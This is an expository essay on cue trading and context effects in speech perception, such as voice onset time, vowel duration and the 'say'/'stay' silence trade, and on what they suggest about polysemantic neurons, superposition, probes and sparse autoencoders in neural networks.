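# Cue trading in speech perception as a model for polysemantic features in neural networks

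## Speech cues and neural network features: the basic concepts

Speech perception research studies how listeners turn sound into consonants, vowels and words. Listeners identify a speech sound from several acoustic properties at once, which phoneticians call cues. In cue trading, a change in one cue can make up for a change in another, so the listener still reports the same sound. A single cue can also count towards different sounds in different contexts.

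Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a problem that looks similar. Many units in a trained network respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what any one unit contributes to the output. Whether research on listeners can help with research on networks depends on how similar the two problems are, and judging that requires fairly exact terms for both.

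### Voice onset time

To say b or p, for example, a speaker closes the lips, lets air pressure build up behind them, then opens them, releasing a short burst of noise. The two consonants differ in what happens in the larynx, where two folds of tissue called the vocal folds vibrate when they are close together and air flows between them. For an English b, the folds start vibrating before the lips open or at about the same time. For p, the folds are apart when the lips open, so air rushes between them with a breathy noise called aspiration, and the vibration starts only after the folds come together.

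Voice onset time (VOT) is the time from the release of a consonant to the start of vocal fold vibration. Haskins Laboratories' *Legacy* page credits the linguists Leigh Lisker and Arthur Abramson with introducing the measure in 1964. Abramson and Whalen (2017), in *Voice Onset Time (VOT) at 50*, take the release as zero, so VOT is negative if vibration starts during the closure and positive if it starts after the release. An English b does not need vibration during the closure. When speakers say *books* on its own, their vocal folds often start vibrating just after the lips open. Loizou (2013), in *Speech Enhancement*, gives typical VOTs of 10–20 milliseconds for b, d and g, and 40–100 milliseconds for p, t and k. Phoneticians call the distinction between these two sets a voicing contrast, and Gelfand (2017), in *Hearing*, describes VOT as the essential cue to it at the start of an utterance.

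To test how VOT affects what listeners hear, an experimenter has to vary it and keep the rest of the syllable constant. Lisker and Abramson used a speech synthesiser to make a series from "ba" to "pa", in which voicing began from 150 milliseconds before the release to 150 milliseconds after it. In *Nevertheless, it persists*, Lehet and Holt (2020) spliced natural recordings into a finer series with steps of 5 milliseconds. Their listeners were most evenly divided at a VOT of 25 milliseconds, where they answered "pa" on 54 per cent of trials.

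Listeners also use cues other than VOT to tell p from b. The fundamental frequency of the voice (F0), the rate of vocal fold vibration, which listeners hear as pitch, tends to start higher after p than after b. Abramson and Whalen report that a change in F0 can move the VOT at which listeners switch from one consonant to the other, and that louder aspiration produces more "voiceless" answers, as if the VOT were longer. Lisker counted 16 cues to voicing between vowels in the middle of English words, the contrast in *rabid* and *rapid*, according to *Modeling the Development of Audiovisual Cue Integration in Speech Perception*. This is a many-to-one mapping, in which several cues signal the same category. The cues differ in weight, which is how strongly each one influences the listener's choice, and a cue's weight can differ from one listener to the next.

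*Experience with speech sounds is not necessary for cue trading by budgerigars* uses the word "cue" loosely, counting as relevant any acoustic property that varies systematically with the distinction in question. In the stricter sense, the one that matters for a comparison with networks, a cue is a measurable acoustic property that listeners use to identify the sound. A property could differ reliably between b and p without affecting what listeners hear.

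### Vowel duration, a cue with several jobs

In a one-to-many mapping, one cue signals different categories depending on context. Vowel duration in English is a good example because many factors affect it. Klatt and Cooper, in *Perception of Segment Duration in Sentence Contexts*, list the vowel itself, the consonant that follows, the syllable's stress, and its position in the word and phrase. Listeners respond to most of these differences. The phonetician Dennis Fry found that changing the relative durations of the vowels in a two-syllable word can change which syllable sounds stressed, and stress distinguishes the noun *permit* from the verb. A longer vowel can also make the next consonant sound voiced, so that *cup* sounds like *cub*.

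In *Studies of Speech Production and Perception*, Blumstein, Bush and colleagues summarise a review by Dennis Klatt, which concluded that the duration of speech segments is often a primary cue to six English distinctions. These include stress, emphasis, the voicing of a following consonant (for vowels at the end of a phrase), the difference between inherently long and short vowels, and whether a syllable ends a phrase.

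Klatt and Cooper's recordings of the word *deal* show how much a vowel can stretch. From the release of the d to the end of the l, the syllable lasted 165 milliseconds in "Bill will play dealer's choice" and 340 milliseconds when the speaker said "Deal" alone. Klatt and Cooper then cut or repeated small pieces of the vowel and asked ten listeners to rate its length. The most natural-sounding duration was 173 milliseconds in the sentence and 309 milliseconds in the one-word utterance. A duration of 250 milliseconds would therefore sound long in the sentence and short in the one-word utterance.

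Speaking rate also affects these cues, since slow speech lengthens both vowels and the VOT of p. *The Effect of Habitual Speech Rate on Speaker-Specific Processing* describes the usual finding for b and p, that people hear the same VOT more often as b in slow speech and as p in fast speech. This is compensation, which means correcting a cue for the value expected from its context, whether that context is the talker, a neighbouring sound or the speaking rate. Compensating for rate poses a puzzle, because a listener needs to know the rate to decide whether a vowel is long for its surroundings, yet vowel durations are a large part of the evidence about rate.

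Vowel duration also affects how listeners hear the consonant before it, though more weakly. When a syllable starts with a sound between b and p, a long vowel makes listeners more likely to hear b. The older explanation is that a long vowel indicates slow speech, and in slow speech a given VOT counts as short. *Cue-integration and context effects in speech* (2012) presents experiments and simulations that support another explanation, in which listeners treat vowel length as one more cue to voicing and combine it with VOT, without using it to estimate speaking rate.

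### Trading relations and context effects

The disagreement depends on a distinction that the speech researcher Bruno Repp drew in 1982 between the direct cues to a sound and their context. Stilp's *Acoustic context effects in speech perception* uses this distinction to decide which studies belong in a review of context effects. In a trading relation, a change in one cue to a contrast offsets a change in another cue to the same contrast, and the listener still reports the same category. For example, two cues distinguish *stay* from *say*: a stretch of silence after the s, and a low starting frequency in the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. *Infant preference for specific phonetic cue relations* explains that listeners need less silence to hear *stay* when the formant starts very low. Such trades have limits, which Best, Morrongiello and Robson (1981) suggest may follow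 from what a human mouth can produce.

A context effect occurs when surrounding sounds that are not direct cues to a contrast change how listeners categorise a sound. Repp's example shows both cue trading and a context effect in one syllable. When people decide whether a syllable begins with s or sh, the hiss of the consonant trades with the formant transitions, the rapid shifts in resonance as the mouth moves into the vowel. Both cues result from how the speaker made the consonant. The identity of the vowel is context, but it also affects the decision. An ambiguous hiss sounds more like s before the vowel of *hoot* than before the vowel of *heat*.

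Stilp doubts that researchers will ever fully agree on where to draw the line, and vowel duration shows why. Lehet and Holt played their ambiguous syllable, the one with a VOT of 25 milliseconds, after a vowel that lasted either 225 or 425 milliseconds. Fifteen listeners answered "pa" on 68 per cent of trials after the short vowel and 47 per cent after the long one. The vowel's sound quality lay between the vowels of *send* and *sand*, so the same difference in duration that shifted their answers was also the only thing that distinguished those two vowels.

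Lehet and Holt classify the vowel's influence on the consonant as a context effect, specifically a contrast effect in which a long vowel makes the VOT after it seem short. They point out that plain tones of different lengths have a similar influence, although tones are not cues to voicing. But English speakers lengthen vowels before voiced consonants, so a phonetician who started from *cup* and *cub* would have good reason to call the vowel a cue, and both descriptions may be right.

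Timing is one way to tell a cue from a context. In *The time-course of speaking rate compensation*, Toscano and McMurray tracked the eye movements of people choosing objects on a display. VOT influenced the choice before the length of the following vowel did, so listeners apparently didn't need the vowel to interpret VOT. The rate of the preceding sentence took effect at the same time as VOT, which suggests that listeners interpret VOT relative to that rate. The vowel therefore looks like a cue here and the sentence rate like a context, although both involve duration.

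Crinnion, Magnuson and Myers (2026), in *Phonetic stability predicts individual differences in acoustic–phonetic cue weighting*, analysed the answers of 67 people who heard sentences ending in an ambiguous word such as *cup* or *cub*. A longer vowel in that word produced more voiced answers, such as *cub*, but slower speech before the word had the opposite effect. Compensation explains the reversal, since a given vowel is short relative to slow speech.

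### Neurons, activation vectors and features

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned number, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron's learned numbers are 0.5 and −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give an output of 0.5, while inputs of 1 and 1 give a sum of −0.5 and so an output of zero.

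A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input. A layer with two neurons produces two numbers, which one can draw as an arrow on paper. Layers in large language models produce thousands, but two are enough to define the terms.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the examples of a text being in French and a text mentioning a dog. Much research assumes that each feature has a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the neurons of a layer, and that the activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. Suppose the direction for French in the two-neuron layer is (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for dogs is (−0.6, 0.8). A French sentence about a dog then produces the vector (0.2, 1.4). Multiplying this vector by a feature's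 direction, number by number, and adding the products gives a reading for that feature. The reading for French is 0.2 × 0.8 + 1.4 × 0.6 = 1, and the reading for dogs is also 1. Both readings are zero for an English sentence that doesn't mention a dog.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

The second neuron in that layer has a value of 0.6 for French and 0.8 for dogs. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things like this is called polysemantic. Researchers have found many such neurons in real networks, including some in image models that respond to both poetry and dice.

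The mixture does no harm in the toy layer. The two directions are at right angles, so the dog does not affect the reading for French, and rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues make the same point with a 45-degree rotation. Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on the choice of axes, but rotating them does not change the angle between two feature directions.

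Superposition is a stronger condition, in which the layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. For example, the toy layer could have a third feature for whether the text asks a question. A plane has no room for a third perpendicular direction, so this one has to overlap with the others. If it lies at (0, 1), an English question with no dog in it produces a reading of 0.6 for French, a false signal called interference. Shi and colleagues use the term superposition only if the directions overlap and some decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Recovery can work when features are rare, because two of them then seldom occur together and a nonlinear decoder can discard small false signals.

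Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer that has no more features than neurons, as the rotated layer shows. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. Someone who knew no phonetics might well call a unit that responds to b, d, g, v and z polysemantic, while a phonetician would recognise that these sounds are all voiced.

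### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a specific property from activation vectors. To look for voicing in a speech network, they might collect its activation vectors for a few thousand recordings of b and p, train the classifier on half of them and count its correct answers on the rest. A high score shows that the vectors contain information about voicing, but not whether the network uses it. Similarly, an acoustic property can vary with a contrast without being a cue that listeners rely on.

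A low score is not conclusive either. Shi and colleagues describe a case where a single number is +1 for one feature and −1 for another. A linear probe can explain at most half of the variation in either feature, but if the features are rare, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not require a list of properties to look for. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and most latents are zero for any one input. Given the vector (0.2, 1.4), an SAE that had learned the three toy directions should set the latents for French and for dogs to 1 and leave the question latent at zero. However, the same vector also equals 0.25 times the French direction plus 1.25 times the question direction. That description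 also uses two latents, so counting active latents is not enough to tell which description is correct.

Latents also have no labels at first, so a person or a language model describes each one by looking at the inputs on which it is active. Shi and colleagues give reasons to be careful with these descriptions. An SAE can split one feature of the network into several latents, and SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A latent with a convincing description may therefore play no part in the network's computation. Better evidence comes from intervention, in which researchers change the activation along the latent's direction and measure the effect on the output.

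### What "several meanings" can refer to

People who say that a feature in a network has several meanings may be referring to a neuron that takes part in many features, like the second neuron of the toy layer. The ambiguity then comes from inspecting the neuron instead of the feature directions. Measuring the layer's activity along those directions removes the ambiguity completely if they are at right angles, but some interference remains if they overlap.

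They may instead mean an SAE latent with an ambiguous label. For example, a latent might be active on the word *bank* in sentences about rivers and in sentences about money. It could represent the spelling, which is one meaning. The SAE could have merged two features that the network keeps separate. Or the sentences could share some property that the labeller had no word for. We can't tell which explanation is right from the label alone, and only some of them involve ambiguity in the network.

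Or they may mean a stable variable that later layers use differently in different contexts. For example, a direction might track whether the score in a sports report is high. In a report on basketball, later layers could use a high score as evidence that the player won. In a report on golf, where the low score wins, they could use the same value as evidence of a loss. A probe would give the same reading in both reports, so a researcher would have to follow what the later layers do with the variable to find the difference.

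Vowel duration, as a speech cue, looks most like the stable variable. A 250-millisecond vowel has the same duration in any sentence, but its effect on the listener's choice changes. Vowel duration also partly resembles superposition, because stress, voicing and speaking rate all affect it and the listener has to separate their effects. But those influences are present in almost every syllable, whereas superposition depends on features that seldom occur together. Another difference is that a cue is a property of the sound, while a feature is inside the network. The closer counterpart of a feature would be whatever response to vowel duration exists in the listener's brain.

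Phoneticians have studied cues and contexts since the 1950s, and interpretability researchers write about directions and interference, but hardly anyone has explicitly compared the two fields. Many of the links between them therefore rest on argument and have not been tested directly.

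## Listening experiments in which one cue makes up for another

### The cues in *rabid* and *rapid*

*"Voicing" in English* (Lisker, 1986) lists 16 possible cues to the difference between *rabid* and *rapid*. Compared with p, a b between vowels usually has a shorter closure (the time for which the lips stay shut), and the vocal folds vibrate for more of it. The vowel before it tends to be longer. F0 and the first formant are also lower where the neighbouring vowels meet the closure. These cues have little in common acoustically, but Lisker noted that most of them could follow from one fairly simple difference in how a speaker controls the larynx while closing and opening the mouth.

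*Voicing in English revisited* (2012) points out that few studies have measured how reliable such properties are. In *Orchestrating Acoustic Cues to Linguistic Effect*, Lisker tested whether three of them change what people hear. He edited recordings of "I think it's rabid" and "I think it's rapid" into eight versions each. The closure lasted 60 or 120 milliseconds and was either silent or filled with the buzz of vocal fold vibration. The stretch before the closure, which is mostly vowel, either kept its original length or was changed to 230 milliseconds, a natural length for both words. Twelve people heard each version five times.

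Changing one acoustic property of a recording rarely changed the word listeners heard. When Lisker silenced the closure of *rabid*, they still answered "rabid" on 95 per cent of trials, and when he lengthened the closure instead, they did so every time. Making both changes reduced this to 15 per cent. The exception was adding voicing to the closure of *rapid*, which left only 12 per cent of answers as "rapid", even though silencing the closure of *rabid* had made little difference. Lisker concluded that a cue's effect depends heavily on the other cues around it. He suspected that some cues can determine the word on their own only in artificial laboratory patterns.

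### How to measure a trade

Testing two values of each property can show that cues combine, but not how much of one cue makes up for a given change in another. To measure that, experimenters synthesise two versions of a continuum, a graded series of sounds like the one from "ba" to "pa", with a second cue fixed at a different value in each version. They play all the sounds in random order and ask listeners which of two words each one is. The category boundary is the point on a series where listeners choose each word equally often. If the second cue affects their choices, the two series have different boundaries, and the distance between them is the size of the trade, in units of the first cue.

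Experimenters need to keep the second cue from being too strong, because it would then determine every answer and the first cue would have no effect. In *Trading Relations Among Acoustic Cues in Speech Perception*, Repp (1983) wrote that any two cues that contribute to the same distinction can be traded against each other within a certain range.

Fitch, Halwes, Erickson and Liberman (1980) tested how two cues trade off in *slit* and *split*. To say *split*, a speaker closes the lips after the s, which leaves a short silence and also changes how the formants move when the lips open again. They made two series of stimuli and varied the length of the silence within each. The formants after the silence suited *slit* in one series and *split* in the other. Listeners needed a significantly longer silence to hear *split* when the formants suited *slit*, so the extra silence made up for the missing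 formant cue.

### *Say* and *stay*

Best, Morrongiello and Robson (1981), in *Perceptual equivalence of acoustic cues in speech and nonspeech perception*, repeated the test with a simpler pair of words, *say* and *stay*. The mouth moves in much the same way for the two words, except that in *stay* the tongue briefly blocks the airflow after the s. The blockage produces both cues to *stay*, the silence and a first formant that starts low.

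Best and colleagues synthesised two versions of the part of "say" or "stay" that follows the s. The first formant started at 230 hertz in one and 430 hertz in the other, and the two versions were identical after the first 40 milliseconds. Without an s in front, listeners always heard the 230-hertz version as "day". They heard the 430-hertz version as "ay" and "day" almost equally often, so it gave weak evidence of a t rather than evidence against one. The researchers then put a natural s before each version, followed by a silence of 0 to 136 milliseconds in steps of 8. Fifteen students labelled each of the 36 resulting sounds ten times.

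The average boundary between *say* and *stay* was at 32.4 milliseconds of silence with a formant onset of 230 hertz, and at 57.1 milliseconds with an onset of 430 hertz. Listeners therefore needed an average of 24.6 milliseconds more silence to compensate for the 200-hertz rise. This trade was in the same direction for every listener, but its size varied almost sixfold, from 9.3 to 54 milliseconds.

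### Cooperating and conflicting cues

A boundary shift reveals little about how the sounds seem to the listener. Listeners who can answer only "say" or "stay" have to give many different sounds the same label, just as they would label *stay* "stay" whether it was whispered or shouted. Two sounds on their respective boundaries could sound clearly different and still split the answers in the same way.

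Best and colleagues tested *say* and *stay* using a harder test that Fitch and colleagues had devised. Listeners heard three sounds, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. In some trials the odd sound differed only in its formant onset. In the rest it differed by 200 hertz in formant onset and by 24 milliseconds in the length of the silence. The two differences cooperated when the sound with the lower onset also had the longer silence, since both favour *stay*, and conflicted when the sound with the higher onset had the longer silence.

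For example, a 430-hertz sound with 24 milliseconds of silence falls 33 milliseconds short of its boundary, and a 230-hertz sound with 48 milliseconds is about 16 milliseconds past its own. The cues in this pair cooperate, and most listeners would call the first sound *say* and the second *stay*. Swapping the silences leaves the 230-hertz sound 8 milliseconds short of its boundary and the 430-hertz sound 9 milliseconds short. The cues now conflict, and listeners would probably hear both sounds as *say*, although the physical difference between them is as large as before.

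Listeners found pairs with two cooperating cues easiest to tell apart, pairs that differed in only one cue harder, and pairs with two conflicting cues hardest. If they had heard silence and formant onset as separate qualities, both kinds of two-cue trial should have been equally easy, and easier than one-cue trials. Instead, adding a second difference made sounds harder to tell apart if it cancelled the first. Fitch and colleagues had found the same for *slit* and *split*. Labelling data alone cannot show this, because they don't measure whether listeners can distinguish two sounds with the same label.

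One objection is that listeners might have silently labelled each of the three sounds and then compared the labels. Raw sounds fade quickly from memory, and these listeners had just spent a session labelling. Best and colleagues calculated how well people would do using only labels, and the predicted scores followed much the same pattern as the real ones.

In a second experiment they therefore tried to discourage labelling. Fourteen new listeners heard pairs of sounds, with only 300 milliseconds between the two sounds in each pair, and judged whether they were the same or different. The listeners were told that most of the different pairs would be versions of the same word, so they should listen for slight differences in sound. They labelled the sounds only afterwards. The order of difficulty stayed the same. The trade was smaller, at 18.5 milliseconds, so a 24-millisecond difference in silence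 overcompensated for the formant onset. Conflicting pairs near the boundary should then have been slightly easier to tell apart than before, and they were.

The labels also did not explain all of the results. Away from the boundary, where both sounds in a pair had the same label, listeners did slightly better than the calculation predicted, and pairs with cooperating cues were still easier to tell apart. Best and colleagues suggested that listeners could hear the difference between a clear t and a weak one, but they said the effect was small and needed replication. Hodgson and Miller (1992), in *Internal phonetic category structure depends on multiple acoustic properties*, supported the idea with ratings. They extended the silence to almost a second and asked listeners to rate each sound from 1 to 10 as an example of *stay*. The best examples had longer silences when the formant started at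 430 hertz than when it started at 230, so the two cues trade inside the category as well as at its boundary.

### Bursts and formant transitions

Most of the synthetic syllables in these early studies lacked one prominent cue, the burst of noise when the speaker releases the consonant. In separate experiments on these bursts, Repp found that silence trades with both the duration and the loudness of the burst in *say* and *stay*. Silence also traded with loudness in *slit* and *split* and in *slash* and *splash*, but only when the burst was weakened, not when it was amplified. Even very faint bursts influenced listeners' answers. Listeners were at least as sensitive to a burst when identifying words as when only trying to detect it.

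These trades have a limit. Repp interpreted earlier studies as showing that listeners seldom hear a t or p after s without at least about 20 milliseconds of silence, however strong the other evidence. Within this limit, the trade seems to be gradual. Wright (1993), in *Trading relations; discreet versus continuous perception*, varied the loudness of the burst in *slit* and *split* and found that it also traded with silence. He considered this incompatible with a theory in which a burst counts only as present or absent.

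Dorman, Studdert-Kennedy and Raphael (1977) studied how much bursts and formant transitions each help listeners tell b, d and g apart. Two speakers recorded the three consonants before nine vowels, which gave 27 syllables per speaker. The experimenters then removed the bursts or moved them from one vowel to another. Bursts carried significant weight in only one of the first speaker's syllables but in 13 of the second speaker's. In syllables where the burst mattered more, the transitions mattered less.

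Dorman and colleagues called the burst and the transitions functionally equivalent. This equivalence differs slightly from the trade in *say* and *stay*, where Best and colleagues changed one cue and measured how much of another would offset it. In the natural syllables, nobody had adjusted the cues to balance each other, but syllables with uninformative bursts tended to have informative transitions. Averaging over syllables would make the burst look like a minor cue, although it was important in about half of the second speaker's syllables.

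### The same sounds heard as speech and as water drips

In their third experiment, Best and colleagues tested whether the trade comes from hearing speech or from hearing sound in general. They replaced each formant with a pure tone that followed its frequency and loudness, and they changed the s into a hiss with a different onset. The result kept the timing and main frequencies of *say* and *stay*, but most people who did not expect speech heard water drips, beeps or other electronic noises.

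Asking listeners to label the sounds "say" or "stay" would have revealed that they could be heard as words, so listeners instead heard three sounds and judged whether the middle one was more like the first or the last. The first was always the equivalent of a clear *say*, with no silence and a high onset, and the last was the equivalent of a clear *stay*. Sixteen of the 22 listeners expected computer sounds, while the experimenters told the other six to listen for the two words. Afterwards, all the listeners filled in a questionnaire about what they had heard.

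Five people had heard *say* and *stay* for at least part of the session, two of them without prompting. Their boundaries were at 27.9 and 45.8 milliseconds, a trade of 17.8, close to the result with synthetic speech. Another five had listened for differences in timing. Their boundaries differed by 6.4 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. Five more had listened for differences in pitch or ringing. They sorted the sounds mainly by formant onset, and no amount of silence fully offset it. The remaining seven had guessed or heard other words, including a pair of French words.

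The groups split in the same way on the odd-one-out test. Listeners who heard *say* and *stay* found cooperating pairs easiest and conflicting pairs hardest. Near the boundary, the timing group did better with two differences than with one, whether or not the differences cooperated. The pitch group was almost perfect on every kind of trial.

This is good evidence that the trade does not follow automatically from the sounds, since all three groups heard the same ones. It is weaker evidence about why. Five people is a small group, and a trade of a few milliseconds in the timing group could easily have gone undetected. The listeners were also not randomly assigned to groups, and hearing words in the sounds may go along with some other ability. Auther, Ochs and Ohde (1992), in *Trading relations for puretone analogues of speech*, ran a similar test with nine listeners. Six heard speech and showed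 evidence of a trade. The other three heard other noises and did not start trading even after several hours, but they were also worse at telling one length of silence from another. Auther and colleagues suggested that the complexity of the sounds had stopped these three from combining the cues, which would mean the trade was missing partly because the task was difficult.

### Why cues trade

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from such results. Liberman, in *Duplex Perception and Integration of Cues*, argued for processes specialised for speech. His main example was "Did you see the gray ship?" With other cues suitably set, lengthening the sh noise makes listeners hear *great* instead of *gray*, so a cue in one word can add a consonant to the end of the word before. Liberman found no fixed time window or particular kind of sound that marked where listeners stop combining cues. They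 seemed to combine whatever resulted from the speaker's intention to produce one consonant, and he did not see how ordinary hearing could do that.

Liberman also described a way to hear one sound as speech and as a chirp at the same time. An experimenter plays a short formant transition, the part that distinguishes *ra* from *la*, to one ear and the rest of the syllable to the other. Listeners hear a complete *ra* or *la* in one ear and a chirp in the other. When Liberman and David Isenberg made the transition louder, the chirp grew louder but the syllable didn't. The transition affected which syllable listeners heard but not how loud it was, which suggested to Liberman that the brain was processing it in two different ways.

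Kingston, Diehl and colleagues (2008) argue in *On the internal perceptual structure of distinctive features* that cues reinforce each other because they have similar effects on the ear. They start from three cues to b between vowels: a low F0, a low first formant and vocal fold vibration that continues into the closure. All three put energy at low frequencies in or near the consonant. Kingston and colleagues compare this to telling a faint blue disk from a faint red one. Adding a blue-green ring to the blue disk and a reddish-orange ring to the red one makes the task easier, because similar hues add up.

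Researchers tested two cues at a time, giving each cue two values that listeners could only just tell apart. Combining the values made four sounds, all within one phonetic category. In each block of trials, listeners learned to sort two of these sounds. One pair combined the values as speech does, for example a low first formant with long voicing and a high first formant with brief voicing. Another pair swapped the combinations, so that the low first formant went with brief voicing and the high one with long voicing. The physical difference between the two sounds was the same in both pairs.

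The score was d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well people tell two sounds apart, corrected for any preference for one of the answers. It equals z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A listener who gives the right response to one sound 84 per cent of the time (hits) and wrongly gives that response to the other sound 16 per cent of the time (false alarms) has a d′ of about 2. If two cues stay separate in perception, d′ should be √(d′₁² + d′₂²) for both the natural and the swapped pair, where d′₁ and d′₂ are the scores for each cue alone. If each cue alone gives a d′ of 1, for example, both pairs should give 1.41. If the cues merge, d′ should be higher for the natural pair than for the swapped one.

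F0 and the first formant each merged with voicing in the closure but, contrary to the original hypothesis, did not merge with each other. Kingston and colleagues concluded that listeners respond to low-frequency energy continuing from the vowel into the consonant, rather than to the total amount of it nearby. Closure duration did not merge with F0. When closure duration was combined with the first formant, listeners did better on the natural pair when F0 was high and on the swapped pair when F0 was low.

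The result for closure duration is hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners merge cues simply because they have learned that the cues occur together. Closure duration varies reliably with F0 and the first formant in English, so it should have merged with both if that idea were right. Kingston and colleagues also ran nonspeech versions of the other combinations, which sounded like two muted trumpet notes with a gap between them. The cues that merged in speech also merged in these versions.

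Trades between quite unlike properties also occur outside speech. When people judge where a sound is coming from, for instance, a difference in arrival time at the two ears can offset a difference in loudness. So trading in general does not require a speech mode. But an auditory account also has to explain the particular trades, such as why the 430-hertz series needed more silence than the 230-hertz series. The most obvious auditory explanation is that the s ends closer in frequency to a 430-hertz onset, which makes the silence between them harder to notice. Best and colleagues answered that, according to earlier research on hearing, people detect a gap more easily when the sounds on either side are close in frequency. On that basis, the 430-hertz series should have needed less silence.

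Remez (1994) also used sine-wave speech to argue against a general auditory account, on the grounds that listeners group its parts into one sound through a specific sensitivity to the way speech varies. That argument is about grouping, which has to happen before any of the parts can trade.

The title of Repp's 1982 review referred to new evidence for a "phonetic mode of perception", but by 1983 he thought that trading relations were specific to speech without being special. On this account, listeners remember typical examples of each category and assign a new sound to the category it resembles most. If typical examples of *say* and *stay* differ in both silence and formant onset, a sound that moves towards *stay* on one of these can move back towards *say* on the other and remain equally close to both words. Trading then follows from any matching process that uses several dimensions (the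 later section on computational models gives the formula). Repp granted that some trades might have purely auditory causes, but he thought it extremely unlikely that all of them did.

His account gives a simple explanation for the link with speech. Listeners who heard water drips had no stored examples of two kinds of drip to match against. But every trial in Best and colleagues' experiment began with a clear *say* equivalent and ended with a clear *stay* equivalent, which differed in both cues. Someone who compared the middle sound with both for overall resemblance should have traded silence against formant onset without knowing any words. Most of the nonspeech listeners instead attended to one cue and neglected the other, so a general matching process would also need some reason to use both, which long experience with a category could supply.

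Best and colleagues recognised that studying animals could help separate general learning from a specifically human faculty. They mentioned pigeons that had learned to pick out oak leaves, perhaps by treating several features of the outline as equivalent. The budgerigar study mentioned earlier has since reported cue trading in birds without experience of speech. This is evidence against a uniquely human mechanism for the trades tested, and suggests that some trades do not need stored examples of words.

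The accounts conflict less than their wording suggests, because they fit different trades best. Similar auditory effects explain the trade between low F0 and voicing in the closure well, since these cues reinforce each other even in trumpet notes. They are a poor explanation for the trade between silence and formant onset, which have no obvious similarity and traded only for people who heard words. General categorisation explains that trade with fewer assumptions than a special speech mode does, provided that listeners have learned to use both cues.

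### Equal answers and identical percepts

The dispute is hard to settle partly because a boundary shift can arise in two ways. Silence and formant onset might blend into a single quality before the listener decides, or the listener might hear both separately and need less silence to report *stay* when the formant onset favours it. Kingston and colleagues show that either process can move the boundary, so they treat a trade in labelling as a measure of response bias and use discrimination to test whether cues have merged.

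Category labels can also affect discrimination tests. Kingston and colleagues read the earlier results for *slit* and *split* and for *say* and *stay* as showing an advantage for cooperating cues only when the two sounds lay on opposite sides of the category boundary. Listeners could then have been helped by a difference in labels, even in the faster same-different task. Best and colleagues reported a small advantage within categories, but they trusted that part of their data least. Kingston and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping all their sounds inside one category, but the effect they studied may be quite different from a trade.

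Sounds that listeners constantly confuse may still differ to the ear. Repp thought that extensive training might reveal auditory differences between them. The listeners who heard water drips of different pitch needed no such training. They picked out the odd sound almost perfectly on the same conflicting trials that people who heard words found hardest. The difference in formant onset had survived the early stages of hearing, so the people who heard words either lost it later or never attended to it. Similarly, a network that gives two inputs the same label may have quite different activation vectors for them, which one could also test with cooperating and conflicting pairs.

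## Listening experiments in which one cue means different things in different contexts

### Vowel duration and stress

An English vowel may be long because its syllable is stressed, because the next consonant is voiced or because the speaker is talking slowly. The wider context also affects duration. Lehiste reports in *Duration* that a test word lasted longer in a short sentence than in longer ones, and that a sentence lasted longer at the end of a paragraph than at the start or in the middle. Experimenters have tested which of these influences listeners can identify from a vowel's length.

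Stress is the oldest case. Lehiste found that a stressed syllable is longer than an unstressed one in the same position. Sally Butterfield and colleagues recorded 12 speakers saying matched words at normal and fast speaking rates. The first vowel of these words ranged from stressed to reduced (weak, like the one that starts *about*). They measured duration, intensity, F0 and vowel quality. Unstressed vowels that keep their full quality, such as the first vowel of *automata*, differed significantly from stressed ones.

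Fry (1965), in *The Dependence of Stress Judgments on Vowel Formant Structure*, tested how much listeners rely on duration. He synthesised *object*, *contract*, *subject* and *digest*, which are nouns when the stress falls on the first syllable and verbs when it falls on the second. He combined three duration ratios between the two vowels with three vowel qualities. A hundred young speakers of southern English heard each version once and judged where the stress fell.

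For *digest*, increasing the ratio of the first vowel's duration to the second's from 0.63 to 1.3 raised the share of "noun" answers from 14 to 76 per cent. Changing the quality of the first vowel, over the widest range that still sounded natural, raised it only from 33 to 56 per cent. Fry calculated that this change in quality had about the same effect as a change of 0.4 in the duration ratio. He kept F0 at 120 hertz and gave both syllables the same peak intensity, so this experiment doesn't show how duration compares with pitch or loudness. Koffi's *A Just Noticeable Difference (JND) Reanalysis Of Fry's Original Acoustic Correlates* (2018) reports that Fry's papers together rank F0 first, then duration, intensity and vowel quality. Koffi also reanalysed the recordings Fry made in 1955 and found that speakers relied more on intensity to mark the nouns and more on duration to mark the verbs.

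Fry varied the ratio between the durations of a word's two vowels. If a speaker slows down and both vowels stretch by the same proportion, the ratio stays the same, so listeners who compare the vowels could judge stress without first working out the speaking rate. This comparison would solve the problem of varying speaking rate if it also worked for the other uses of duration.

### Vowel duration, voicing and speaking rate

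In English words spoken just before a pause, vowels are about 1.4 times as long before a voiced consonant as before a voiceless one, according to Tauberer (2009). The difference shrinks substantially in fluent speech and may disappear. If a speaker's vowel lasts 100 milliseconds before a final t, a vowel of 140 milliseconds could mean either a final d at the same speaking rate or a final t at a rate 1.4 times slower.

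A ratio looks promising here as well, because the consonant tends to be shorter where the vowel is longer. *Postvocalic Consonantal Voicing and Constancy of Syllable Duration* (1986) describes an earlier finding by Robert Port that the two differences cancel out, so that voicing does not affect the total length of vowel and consonant. But Luce and Charles-Luce (1985) measured words in several positions and contexts and found that vowel duration best distinguished voiced from voiceless consonants, while neither closure duration nor its ratio to vowel duration did so consistently.

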